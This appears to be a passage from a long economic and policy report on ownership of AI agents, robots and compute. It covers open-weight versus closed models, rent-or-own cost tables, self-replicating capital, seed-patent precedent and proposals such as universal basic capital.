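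There is still little evidence that these laws lower costs, but there is better evidence that voluntary promises don't work. Deere had signed agreements with farm groups to make tools and parts available, but 404 Media reports that the tools and parts were often unavailable, worse than the dealers' versions or unreasonably expensive. The agreements had few or no means of enforcement. The FTC's settlement will be a more useful test, because Deere must file compliance reports and the FTC can extend the ten-year term if Deere breaks the rules.

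Some farmers avoid the problem by buying simpler machines, and 404 Media has reported booming demand for a new tractor without the usual electronics. Robot buyers can't do the same, so a right to run other software would be more valuable to them than a right to repair. Running other software would let an owner change what a robot does and keep using it if the maker closed or raised its fees.

After Embodied announced that it was closing, former staff developed OpenMoxie, a program that lets owners run a replacement server for the company's robot on a home computer. A robot can therefore keep working after its maker's service ends, but in this case that depended on cooperation from people who knew the system, and owners needed some technical skill.

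American law makes such rescues harder without the maker's help. Since 1998, it has generally prohibited people from breaking software locks, even on machines they own. The Librarian of Congress can grant exceptions, and since 2015 one has covered repairs and lawful changes to cars and tractors. But the exception doesn't permit anyone to sell a tool for breaking the lock, and few owners could write their own.

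Owners also stay with one maker because it holds the data their machines generate. The EU's Data Act, which also covers switching between clouds, gives users of connected machines a right to that data and lets them pass it to another company. A farmer could send a tractor's engine data to an independent mechanic. But the mechanic could not use the data to develop a competing tractor, and the right generally excludes what the maker has inferred from the data. So a household changing robots might be able to take a record of its chores but not the skills its old robot had learned. As with the cloud rules, it is too early to tell whether customers switch more often.

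None of these measures would generally override a contract that forbids an owner to resell a robot or earn money with it. Those restrictions could be the most damaging ones for a small business that planned to earn its income from robots. The 1956 decree against IBM went further than modern repair laws by also giving customers a right to buy the machines. A similar rule for robots would also have to cover software, because a new owner could do little with the body alone.

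## Who owns AI agents: models, weights and computing power

A family that buys a robot owns at least its body, even if the maker controls the software, but someone who uses an AI agent usually owns no part of it. The customer pays to send requests to a model that one company owns and that often runs on another company's chips.

### What the customer holds

The model behind the bakery chain's bookkeeping agent is a set of weights, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training. The chain never receives a copy of the weights. It owns its invoices and bank records, but the agent's notes and instructions may be stored on the developer's servers. The chain also keeps whatever it saves on bookkeeping, minus the fee for the agent.

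The person who works with the agent may own even less. If the chain's office manager runs the agent, the employer pays for access and keeps the savings. A freelance bookkeeper would keep the client's payment, but only until competitors with the same agent cut their prices.

The chain could instead download an open-weight model and run it on chips it rents or buys. The table shows who would hold each part of the agent.

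| Part of the agent | Subscription to a closed model | Open-weight model on rented chips | Open-weight model on owned chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer | Customer has a licensed copy | Customer has a licensed copy |
| Computers | Developer or cloud company | Cloud company | Customer |
| Business records | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Agent's memory and set-up | Often on the developer's servers | Customer | Customer |
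| Income from the work | Customer, after fees | Customer, after rent | Customer, after power, repairs and loan payments |

A licensed copy gives the customer more control than a subscription does. According to Novaknown's *Rented AI Is the 1960s Computer Utility, and Your Laptop Wins* (2026), OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro plan still costs $200 a month but buys half as much use as before. A downloaded model keeps working the same way whatever its developer decides.

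Having a copy of the model still falls short of full ownership. Some licences restrict commercial use (Gillin, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, 2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none fully disclosed how its training data was put together. A user can run such a model and train it further, but can't rebuild it from scratch and depends on the developer for the next version.

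### How agents create lock-in

Garicano and Saa-Requejo pointed out that changing a setting may be enough to replace a model that only answers requests, but an agent that has worked somewhere for a year is harder to replace.

The bakery's agent may have a note that one flour supplier always bills twice and corrects the error later. It is connected to the bank, the tills and the tax authority's website. The manager lets it pay invoices under $500 without asking, because it has made few mistakes. A new agent could read the notes if the old provider allowed the chain to export them, but the manager would have no reason yet to trust it with payments.

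Suppose a competing agent costs $100 less a month. For the first 13 weeks, the chain pays an accountant $60 an hour to spend five hours a week checking the new agent's work. The checking costs $3,900, which the chain needs 39 months to recover, even if the old provider charges no exit fee.

Connections to tools are probably the easiest part to move, because many agents use a common standard for them, the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024. Memory would also be easy to move if customers kept it in their own ordinary files.

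In *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better*, Falconer (2026) considers depending on one provider a bigger risk than choosing the wrong model. Falconer works for the software company Confluent, but his view seems sound. He cites a survey by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in which 37% of enterprises ran five or more models. A company can use five models and still have an agent that it can't easily move to another provider, so the survey doesn't show that lock-in is rare.

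Customers may also improve an asset the developer owns. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training their models directly on users' feedback. If the contract allowed it, the bakery's corrections would help improve the bookkeeping agent its competitors use, and the developer would collect the fees.

### Who pays for training and who owns the chips

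Developing a leading model costs more than most companies could raise. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. About half of its 2025 computing power went to research and training and the rest to serving customers. At the same split, research and training will take about $25 billion in 2026. In 2024, most of this work was experiments, not final training runs, so a competitor that knew which experiments had succeeded could catch up for much less.

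Some leading developers own few of the chips they use. Epoch AI, a research group, measures computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Developer | Computing power used, December 2025 | Who owns most of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100s | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Its parent, Meta |
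| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Its parent, SpaceX |

These are middle estimates, and some are very uncertain. Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

Ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone holds around a quarter of all the computing power sold since 2022. Epoch's data don't cover every chip and leave out personal computers such as Apple's laptops. Epoch also assigns ownership informally rather than by strict legal tests.

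The largest owners are investing at a pace few others could match. In *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) adds up their planned capital spending for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX. The total of up to $828 billion covers buildings and other equipment as well as chips. In the third quarter, all of these companies except Microsoft spent more on capital investment than their operations brought in, and some are borrowing or raising money to cover the difference.

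Borrowing on this scale could eventually reduce concentration. If AI earned less than the companies expect, they might have to sell chips cheaply, and smaller firms could buy them. So far, however, the five largest owners have increased their share of the chips.

### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models can hold down leading developers' prices only if they stay close behind the best closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days by finding when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open one. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337 on an index of AI ability, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Using a different index, Epoch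 AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

Performance gaps vary widely between tasks, which an average does not show. On a test of work at a computer's command line, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%, according to PyTorchKR's *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026). On a test of rebuilding whole programs, Kimi scored 31.5% and a commercial model scored 65.0%. Raschka adds that developers may have reached these levels earlier with private models, so the true lag is probably longer.

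A lag of a few months matters more in some jobs than in others. The bakery's accounts don't get harder because a competitor has a newer agent. But a trading firm with the second-best agent could lose money on nearly every deal with a firm that has the best one. Open-weight models therefore do more to spread the benefits of routine work than of work where people compete directly.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, probably shortens the lag, because the follower can skip some of the experiments the leader ran. But the follower still needs many chips of its own, and it can't distill a model that the developer keeps private. Leading developers could respond by releasing their best models later or to fewer customers. Outsiders can't easily tell how much Moonshot has relied on distillation. Interconnects attributes the success of Kimi K3, the previous version, to steady improvement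 in data, algorithms and tools, with far fewer resources than OpenAI or Anthropic has.

### What a strong open-weight model needs

Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but its weights take up 1.56 terabytes and must fit in the memory of the chips that run them. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) compares machines and finds that only one, with eight Nvidia B300 chips, has enough memory to run the model on its own. Spheron, which rents out chips, charged about $54 an hour for that machine in November 2026, or about $472,000 for a full year. At that price, the customer can lose the machine at short notice.

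When the machine handled 64 requests at once, it cost $6.65 per million tokens of output. Moonshot charges $10 per million tokens of output and $2 per million of input for the same model. Renting the machine can therefore save money, but only if the customer keeps it busy enough. If it were busy a third of the time, the cost would rise to about $20 per million tokens of output.

Smaller models run on computers that people can own. Novaknown reports that a $6,699 MacBook Pro can run OpenAI's largest open model at a good speed. aistack's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), from a benchmarking project of the research institute imec, found weaker results with a desktop AI computer, which could serve one programmer at a time and took almost three times as long as Anthropic's coding agent. The small model that fitted on it solved 37% of a set of coding tasks, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved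 62.5%.

Data centres have also made desktop computers more expensive, because both use the same kind of memory. Digital Matters' *Local AI Hardware Prices Nearly Doubled in 2026* (2026) gives the example of a desktop computer from the company Framework that rose in price from $1,999 in February 2025 to $2,459 in January 2026.

Large owners also get more from each dollar of hardware. In tests of Kimi K3, processing tokens cost 23% less on an Nvidia system that links 72 chips in one rack than on B300 chips in smaller machines, according to SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for Kimi K3*.

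### Renting and owning at low and high use

The aistack tests make it possible to compare the two for a model nearly as good as the best. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, solved about as many of the 64 coding tasks as Claude Opus 4.8. Running the 64 tasks through a hosted service cost $92, or $1.44 each. A machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips completed them in 101 minutes.

The figures imply that such a machine costs about $360,000, or $72,000 a year if it lasts five years. If power and upkeep, which the figures leave out, add $28,000 a year, the owner pays $100,000 a year no matter how little the machine does. Running day and night, it could complete about 333,000 tasks a year.

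| Tasks per year | Share of capacity | Cost of rented access | Cost of owned machine | Owner's cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.6% | $2,900 | $100,000 | $50.00 |
| 70,000 | 21% | $101,000 | $100,000 | $1.43 |
| 200,000 | 60% | $288,000 | $100,000 | $0.50 |

A person who gives an agent eight tasks every working day gives it 2,000 a year and should clearly rent. A firm would need about 35 such people to break even on owning the machine. If they all worked the same eight hours, they would keep it almost fully busy, and it would be very slow. A company whose agents also work through the night could break even much more easily.

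Many firms would use slightly too little of the machine's capacity to break even. aistack cites data showing that companies use 15–22% of the capacity of chips that serve their own programmers. If better chips made the machine obsolete after three years, the owner would have to use about 31% of its capacity to break even.

Competition among hosting services can also weaken the case for buying hardware, because it makes access to good models cheap. DeepSeek charges so little for one of its smaller open-weight models that a company would have to keep its own four-chip machine busy 89% of the time to beat the price. The testers recommend buying hardware for privacy and control rather than to save money.

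### Whether free models spread ownership

Suppose two firms download the same model, but one has a single machine to run it on and the other has 10,000. Their agents are equally skilled, but the second firm can do 10,000 times as much work. Since nobody can charge much for a model that is free to copy, the income goes to whoever has the chips, the electricity and the customers.

Recent history fits this account. SemiAnalysis scored open and closed models on a common scale. In its first comparison, Meta's open Llama 2 scored 40 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76. By December 2024 the gap had nearly closed, with the open DeepSeek V3 scoring 94 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scoring 96. Open models stayed close over the next year, yet the five largest owners of computing power held a bigger share of it at the end of 2025 than in early 2024. Open models didn't prevent that increase, though they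 may not have caused it.

People are also using open-weight models far more. The software company Vercel runs a service that passes developers' requests to various models, and the open-weight share of its traffic rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, Gillin reports. But developers who use such a service are renting access to somebody else's computers. And in September 2026, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, paid nearly $13 billion for Hugging Face, a site that hosts more than three million models.

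Novaknown predicts that computers on people's desks will win in the end, as they did against the shared computers of the 1960s. The comparison leaves out that companies later went back to renting computing power. The prediction could still come true for many tasks if developers keep fitting more ability into smaller models. A household would then own a capable agent but would compete for paid work with companies that could run millions of copies.

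Open models spread control even when they bring in little money. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language. The licence keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. No company had a commercial reason to offer such a model for rent.

### Why developers hold models back

A developer can cut off a customer who uses a hosted model to plan a cyberattack, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Those people can also retrain the model not to refuse requests.

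Moonshot tried to reduce this risk by removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The model's score on the company's own test of exploiting software flaws fell from 90.5% to 81%, so it kept most of the ability.

Delaying the release of model weights may help protect people from hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that open-weight models lag further behind closed models in hacking than in general ability. Software companies therefore have about half a year to use closed models to find and fix flaws in their products before anyone can run an equally skilled model unsupervised. This is a good reason to hold back the newest weights, but a weaker reason to hold back old ones when equally capable models are already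 public.

Developers also have a commercial reason to keep weights private, since a company that spends $25 billion a year on research can't easily recover that money by giving the results away. Both reasons lead to the same decision, so outsiders can't tell which matters more. According to Mozilla, the US government considered banning open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have made some misuse harder, but it would also have protected closed developers from their cheapest competitors.

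### Giving people computing power

If income from AI goes to the owners of computing power, governments or companies could give everyone some computing power. In May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested on the *All-In* podcast that "universal basic compute" might replace a basic income. Each person would receive a share of the computing power behind a future model, and could use it, sell it or donate it to a cause such as cancer research.

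Such a slice would be tiny now. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025 and about a billion users. If it had divided all its computing power equally among them, each user would have received about 15 hours on one chip per year, and OpenAI would have had nothing left for training or for paying customers. Those hours would be worth about $34 at the $2.20 an hour that Spheron charged for an H100 in November 2026. With a hundred times as many chips, each user would get $3,400 a year if the hourly price stayed the same, but that many chips would probably lower it.

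How much control people gained would depend on what they received. A right to a number of tokens from OpenAI's model would be like a voucher, because OpenAI could change the model or forbid some uses. A right to hours on a chip, to run any model the holder chose, would be closer to property. Either way, the chips would stay in a company's data centre, and the company would keep most of the residual control.

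Most people would probably sell their slice of computing power, since few have enough work for it. The grant would then be a cash income that rose and fell with the price of computing. It would be poor insurance for workers if wages also follow that price, as in Restrepo's model, because cheaper computing would reduce both wages and the grant's value. Chips also become obsolete within a few years, so somebody would have to keep renewing the grant, and could stop.

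Existing public programmes are more modest and give people access instead of income. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot in 2024 that offers researchers free computing time. A Swiss public consortium used public supercomputers to train a national model and released its weights, data and training code, according to Mozilla. Anyone with a supercomputer could therefore rebuild the model, which isn't possible with most open-weight models.

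## What changes when machines can make more machines

Anyone who has a model's weights can copy an AI agent in minutes, but each copy needs chips and electricity, and people still help produce both. Robots are harder to copy. If machines could do all the work of making chips, power stations and robots, the number of machines could grow without more workers. Whoever had the right to copy them could then end up owning most of them.

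### A supply chain that reproduces itself

The mathematician John von Neumann studied self-reproduction in the 1940s. He imagined a machine floating in a sea of loose parts, following coded instructions to assemble them into another machine like itself. According to *From Idea to Reality*, he wanted such machines to do useful work as well as reproduce. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that his first design ignored fuel and energy and assumed the parts were already available.

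Self-replicating capital is a stock of machines that can produce more of the same machines without being limited by the supply of labour. The stock would include mines, power stations and chip factories as well as robots, because a robot factory can't make its own steel, chips and electricity. Self-replication therefore makes more sense as a property of a whole supply chain. Trammell and Patel point out that the chain can be so long that no single factory could copy itself on site.

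Von Neumann also worked out how fast such a system could grow. Suppose an economy has 10 robots and 10 tonnes of steel, and a year later 13 robots and 15 tonnes of steel. If it needs the two in equal amounts, it has grown by only 30%, because robots are in short supply. It could grow faster by using more of its robots to build robots and fewer to make steel. Von Neumann showed how to find the mix that gives the fastest lasting growth, in which everything expands at the same rate.

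### Growth when output is proportional to capital

In today's economy, a firm that doubles its machines but not its staff gets much less than double the output. If robots supply the labour, the firm can double its machines and its robots together, and output doubles too. Output Y is then proportional to capital K:

Y = AK

Here A is the yearly output from each dollar of capital. If the economy invests a fraction s of its output and loses a fraction δ of its capital to wear each year, capital changes by sAK − δK. Dividing by K gives the growth rate g, and the doubling time follows from it:

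g = sA − δ

Doubling time in years = 0.69/g

| Output per dollar of capital (A) | Share invested (s) | Yearly wear (δ) | Growth rate (g) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.33 | 20% | 5% | 1.7% | 42 years |
| $0.33 | 80% | 5% | 22% | 3.2 years |
| $1.00 | 40% | 10% | 30% | 2.3 years |
| $1.00 | 80% | 10% | 70% | 1 year |
| $1.00 | 80% | 40% | 40% | 1.7 years |

If robots could staff factories, owners would have reason to invest far more than they do now. Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Building many more factories today would be pointless because there aren't enough workers to staff them.

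Even with high investment, growth is slow if each machine produces little. In an earlier example, the return on capital fell towards a floor of about 6% as machines outnumbered workers. That floor would be the value of A in this model. An economy with an A of 6% and yearly wear of 5% could grow only 1% a year, even if it invested all its output. Fast growth therefore requires robots that can replace people and are cheap compared with what they produce.

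While technology stays the same, the growth rate is constant. If inventors raise A from $1.00 to $1.20 in the fourth row of the table, growth rises from 70% to 86% a year and stays there. Trammell and Patel argue from this that capital has never reproduced itself without labour. If it had, each invention would have permanently raised the growth rate, but the richest economies have grown at a roughly steady pace for centuries.

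*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews several kinds of growth model and finds that fully automating production would greatly raise growth. If machines also did the research, growth would keep accelerating.

### Estimates of an industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 essay by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how this might happen. They expect three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and factories and robots together can copy themselves about once a year using today's physical technology. Finally, very small machines build things at the scale of molecules and might copy themselves in days or weeks. The third stage is the most speculative, because nobody has built such machines.

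The estimates for the first two stages assume that AI can already do all the thinking involved in production, including design, planning and the control of robots. So they don't help us predict when such AI will arrive.

Binder, who works at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure for robot factories by a different method. He started with US government tables, based on surveys of businesses, that show what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. He then added the cost of robots and chips to replace every worker and applied von Neumann's method. In the resulting model, the economy doubles its physical output about once a year. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years.

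This result would not change much even if robots were much more expensive than Binder expects. A $30,000 robot that replaced $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, they would still be a small part of what the economy had to build.

The yearly doubling is the maximum rate, for an economy that makes almost nothing except machines, materials, energy and factories. If people consumed half of the output, production would double every 20 months. Growth would also start more slowly, because today's factories mostly make things for consumers. Binder estimates that total production would take several years to double once AI could do all human work. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery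 and builders.

The tables are good evidence about how much steel and electricity it takes to make a machine, but weaker evidence about how fast particular industries could expand, because one industry in the tables can contain thousands of products. If the supply of a single part can't grow quickly, manufacturers along the whole chain have to wait for it or find a substitute.

Epoch AI has found that the supply of precision gearboxes for humanoid joints currently limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times output at the time of its estimate. Epoch expects that limit to rise as suppliers respond, but new factories take time to build. Output of all types of robot combined now doubles about every three years.

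### Energy, materials, land and rules

Minerals are unlikely to stop the growth by themselves. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so a fivefold rise in its costs would take up about another 4% of output. Oil is scarcer, and Binder expects cheap reserves to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last much longer, but burning them on that scale would severely damage the climate. An economy that relied on solar panels, batteries and nuclear power instead would double about every two years at today's costs.

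Solar power also takes up land. If a square kilometre of solar farm produces 100 gigawatt-hours a year, replacing all of America's present electricity generation would take about 43,000 square kilometres, or half a percent of the country's land. After seven doublings of output, solar farms would take up 60%. At one doubling a year, land could become a serious limit within a decade, and landowners could collect much of the income that would otherwise go to owners of robots.

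Some jobs might still need people, but output could grow a lot before a shortage of workers limited it. If machines could do 19 of every 20 tasks, workers could all move to the remaining one, and output could grow about twentyfold before it required more workers. This assumes people can learn the remaining jobs and are willing to move to them.

Governments could also restrict robots, power stations or mines. Binder doubts that this would last, because a country that allowed robot factories would soon be much richer than one that didn't. This argument is strong when one country acts alone, but weaker when the restrictions come from the few countries that supply the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, because a robot economy elsewhere would have to do without those supplies or spend years developing its own.

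### How much capital already reproduces itself

Trammell has proposed the network-adjusted capital share as a measure of how close an industry is to producing without labour. It traces what happens to each dollar a customer spends on a product.

He explained it to Epoch AI using the example of a $5 cup of coffee. Suppose $1 goes to the café's staff, $1 to its owners, and $3 to suppliers of beans, cups and electricity. The suppliers pay their own workers, owners and suppliers, and so on down the chain. Leaving aside taxes, the whole $5 eventually goes to labour or capital. If every business in the chain divides its revenue in the same way as the café, half goes to labour and half to capital.

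Now suppose the café replaces its staff with machines, and the $1 that went to wages goes to its owners instead. The café itself pays nothing for labour, but its suppliers still do. Capital's share is then:

Capital share = 0.4 + (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.7

The café looks fully automated to its customers, yet 30% of what they pay still goes to workers. That share would fall to zero only if every supplier also stopped paying for labour, and production could then continue without people. Economists can calculate the share for every industry at once by solving a set of equations like this one, using the same kind of tables as Binder.

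The figures have hardly changed. In June 2026, Trammell told Patel that the share for American computers and electronics had been stable at around 50%. The share for semiconductors alone is also about half, but those data come out only every five years. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of 12 indicators that Trammell helps run, reported in July 2026 that the share for electronics was flat or slightly falling. The highest share in any industry was also flat, and below its peak earlier this century.

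Other indicators in the set have moved in the direction automation would push them. Capital's share of income across the whole economy is still rising, and information equipment's share of all business equipment is back to its level in the early 2000s. But output and productivity are growing at close to their usual pace, and the lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

The measure has limits as an early warning. Trammell compares watching such data to forecasting the weather by looking out of the window, though he thinks a rising capital share in semiconductors could give some notice. American figures could also miss more advanced automation abroad, for example in Japan. Capital income also includes profits from market power, so capital's share could rise because a chipmaker raised its prices, even if no machine replaced a worker. Still, a flat share of about half is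 fairly strong evidence that these supply chains depended heavily on labour when the data were collected.

### Who may make the copies

Suppose machines become able to copy themselves. A household has one robot and a firm has 1,000. Each robot can make one copy a year, and none wears out. After ten years, the firm has 1,024,000 robots from its own copying. The table shows what the household has under different rules.

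| Household's position at the start | Its robots after ten years | Its share of all robots |
|---|---|---|
| One robot, free to copy | 1,024 | 1 in 1,001 |
| One robot, gives the firm every second copy | About 58 | About 1 in 17,800 |
| One robot, no right to copy | 1 | About 1 in a million |
| 1,000 robots, no right to copy | 1,000 | 1 in 1,025 |

If a household is allowed to copy its one robot and its stock doubles every year, after ten years it will have slightly more robots than a household that started with 1,000 and isn't allowed to copy them. After 20 years it will have about a million. Over ten years, the right to copy matters as much as the number of robots a household starts with, and it matters more the longer the copying continues.

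Under American patent law, someone who buys a patented machine may use, repair and resell it, but may not build a second one. So a robot maker wouldn't need a special contract to stop customers from copying a patented design. It could also write software that prevented its robots from assembling certain parts, or sell household robots but keep the machines that make them.

An equal right to copy robots wouldn't guarantee that everyone's holdings grow at the same rate. A household robot that has to cook, clean and earn money has less time to make copies, whereas a firm can put its whole fleet to work building new robots. This would add to the advantages that rich owners already get from saving more and earning higher returns.

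Starting late also leaves an owner further behind when the number of robots doubles every year. A household that needs five years to save for its first robot buys it when the firm has 32,000. Falling robot prices would make up for the delay only if they halved every year, so that the household's savings bought 32 robots instead of one. Binder similarly argues that a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much if economies double every year.

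### How farmers lost the right to copy seed

Seeds are the best precedent for machines that make more machines, because they are productive goods that copy themselves. For thousands of years, farmers kept part of each harvest to plant the next year. A farmer who bought a better variety could keep growing it without paying again.

In the 1930s, American farmers began buying hybrid corn seed every year instead of saving seed from their harvest. Breeders cross two inbred lines to get a first generation that yields far more than either parent. The next generation yields less and varies from plant to plant, so a farmer who saves the seed loses much of the benefit. Hybrids covered almost none of America's corn land in 1930 and about 95% of it by 1960. Farmers switched because buying new seed every year was more profitable, not because a law required it.

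Soybeans and wheat breed true, so farmers kept saving their seed, and a 1970 law that gave breeders rights over new varieties still allowed this. Patents were stricter. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed patents on living things that people had engineered, and in 2001 it confirmed that patents could cover crops. Monsanto began selling Roundup Ready soybeans, which survive the weedkiller glyphosate, in 1996. Its licence let farmers plant the seed for one season and sell the harvest, but not replant any of it.

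Vernon Bowman, a farmer in Indiana, looked for a way around the licence. He bought ordinary soybeans from a grain elevator, which sells them mainly for food and animal feed, and planted them as a cheap second crop. Many of these beans had the Roundup Ready trait because most of his neighbours grew Roundup Ready beans. Bowman sprayed his field with glyphosate, which killed the plants without the trait, and saved seed from the survivors. He did this for eight seasons.

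Monsanto sued Bowman in 2007 and won about $84,000. Bowman argued that a patent holder's rights over an object end when somebody buys it, a rule called patent exhaustion. In *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him. It held that exhaustion let him eat the beans, feed them to animals or resell them, but not make new ones by planting and harvesting. Bowman also argued that the beans had copied themselves. Justice Elena Kagan rejected this "blame-the-bean defense" because he had chosen to plant, spray and harvest them.

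The seed industry became much more concentrated over the same period. More than a hundred companies sold hybrid corn in its early years, many using parent lines from public universities. By 2018–20, two companies, Bayer and Corteva, accounted for more than half of American sales of corn, soybean and cotton seed. The US Department of Agriculture reported in 2023 that the average price of crop seed had risen 270% since 1990, while crop prices had risen 56%.

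It is hard to tell how much of this happened because farmers could no longer save seed. Their dependence on bought seed did not concentrate the industry by itself. Many small firms prospered after hybrids made farmers buy corn seed every year, since public parent lines let many firms produce the seed. Patents later gave large companies more reason to buy seed firms, but engineered crops were also expensive to develop and get approved. Mergers, such as Bayer's purchase of Monsanto in 2018, accounted for much of the remaining concentration. Farmers paid higher prices, but the new seeds gave bigger harvests or made weeds easier to control.

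The early history of hybrid corn suggests that robot ownership could stay fairly broad among producers if many firms had the right to copy the machines, even if households did not.

### Where robots differ from seeds

A farmer who saved seed already had the land, rain and sunlight needed to grow more. A household that owned a robot would need metal, chips, gearboxes and power to copy it, so a legal right to copy would be worth little by itself. In practice, the household would have to pay a factory to build the copy. The right would still help if it let competing factories use the same design, much as rival makers built computers that ran the same software as IBM's.

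Losing the right to copy could hurt a robot's owner much more than it hurt farmers. Saving seed spared farmers a yearly bill but didn't make their farms grow, since a farmer with 200 acres needs only enough seed for 200 acres. A robot owner's fleet could grow, because the copies could make further copies, at least until land, energy or customers ran out.

Patents also expire, usually 20 years after the inventor applies for them. The patent on the first Roundup Ready soybeans ended in 2015, and the University of Arkansas released a variety with the same trait whose seed farmers could save. Twenty years is short for plant breeding, but a robot fleet that doubled every year would grow a millionfold before its patent expired. Copyright in the robots' software would last far longer.

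The *Bowman* ruling may not settle how courts treat machines that copy themselves. Kagan limited it to the case before the court and noted that other products might reproduce outside the buyer's control, or as an incidental step in using them for something else. American copyright law already allows the owner of a program to copy it if running it requires a copy. A court might similarly let a robot replace its own worn arm, but that repair would still leave the household with only one robot.

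Households that don't copy machines themselves could still share in the growth by owning part of a firm that does. In the example, a household with 0.1% of the firm's shares would start with a claim on one robot. If the firm issued no new shares, the household would have a claim on 1,024 robots after ten years, but little control over them.

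## Policies that spread capital or its income

Most households own few shares in the firms that might build self-copying machines, and may lose the wages they would need to buy more. Economists, politicians and AI companies have therefore proposed giving people capital, or taxing its owners and sharing the proceeds. The proposals differ in how much money they would provide and how much say citizens would have over the machines.

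### From charity to a shut-off switch

Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control they give citizens.

| Policy | What each citizen gets | Who controls the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts, if the owners choose to make them | The owners |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the state | The owners, within the law |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends or public services | The state, as a shareholder |
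| Universal basic capital | Shares or other assets that yield income | Citizens, as shareholders |
| Basic capital with a shut-off right | The same, plus a way to stop some machines | Citizens, directly |

People on a basic income can influence robots and AI agents only by electing a government that taxes and regulates the owners, and a company may escape those taxes and regulations by moving abroad. A sovereign wealth fund that owned part of the company would still receive dividends and vote its shares after the move. Universal basic capital gives the dividends and votes to citizens directly.

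The ranking is approximate. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that a public fund that voted its shares aggressively could give citizens more influence than shares they held individually. Ten million people with a few shares each would struggle to agree on a board candidate, and a government could hand out non-voting shares.

Under the proposal in the last row of the table, each citizen would own some equipment fitted with a device to redirect, shut down or even destroy it. People could then withdraw machines from production much as strikers withdraw their labour. Trammell and Ho offer this mainly to illustrate the principle, and warn that a badly designed version would be extremely dangerous. One household's device would have little effect, so people would still have to organise. A hacker who gained control of the devices could stop much of the economy.

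Policies that give people ownership are a form of predistribution. Legal Theory Blog's *Liu on Technology Governance in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises an article by Ava Liu of Harvard Law School, who defines the term as distributing power over economic outcomes before the market produces them, instead of taxing and transferring income afterwards. Besides ownership, Liu includes workers' bargaining power, public production, and control over how firms are run. She favours giving workers a say in which technology their employers adopt, which American labour law largely leaves to employers. Having that say could help people during the transition but would do nothing for those who no longer have an employer.

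### Why give people capital instead of cash

Anyone who receives cash can buy shares with it, so the state needs a reason to make that choice for them. Trammell and Ho suggest that people who have always lived on wages may save too little or invest badly. Wide ownership may also protect everyone from domination by a few owners, but people would ignore this benefit to others when deciding how many shares to buy. A large public fund could also invest in private companies that are closed to small savers.

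Shares also provide insurance. Suppose one person gets a basic income of $1,000 a year and another gets $20,000 in shares that pay 5%, which is also $1,000 a year. If AI makes companies ten times as profitable and dividends rise equally, the shareholder gets $10,000 a year, while the other person still gets $1,000 unless politicians raise the basic income. If AI disappoints and dividends halve, the shareholder gets only $500 but probably still has a job. A basic income funded by taxes on wages would be shortest of money when people needed it most.

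The main difficulty is that people can sell their shares. A family behind on its rent might sell all $20,000 worth and lose the income for good. A ban on sales would prevent this, but it would also stop the family from using the money to retrain or start a business. The ban would have to cover loans too, since the family could otherwise borrow against its future dividends. American law already stops people from borrowing against their public pensions, and Trammell and Ho note that a basic income might need the same protection.

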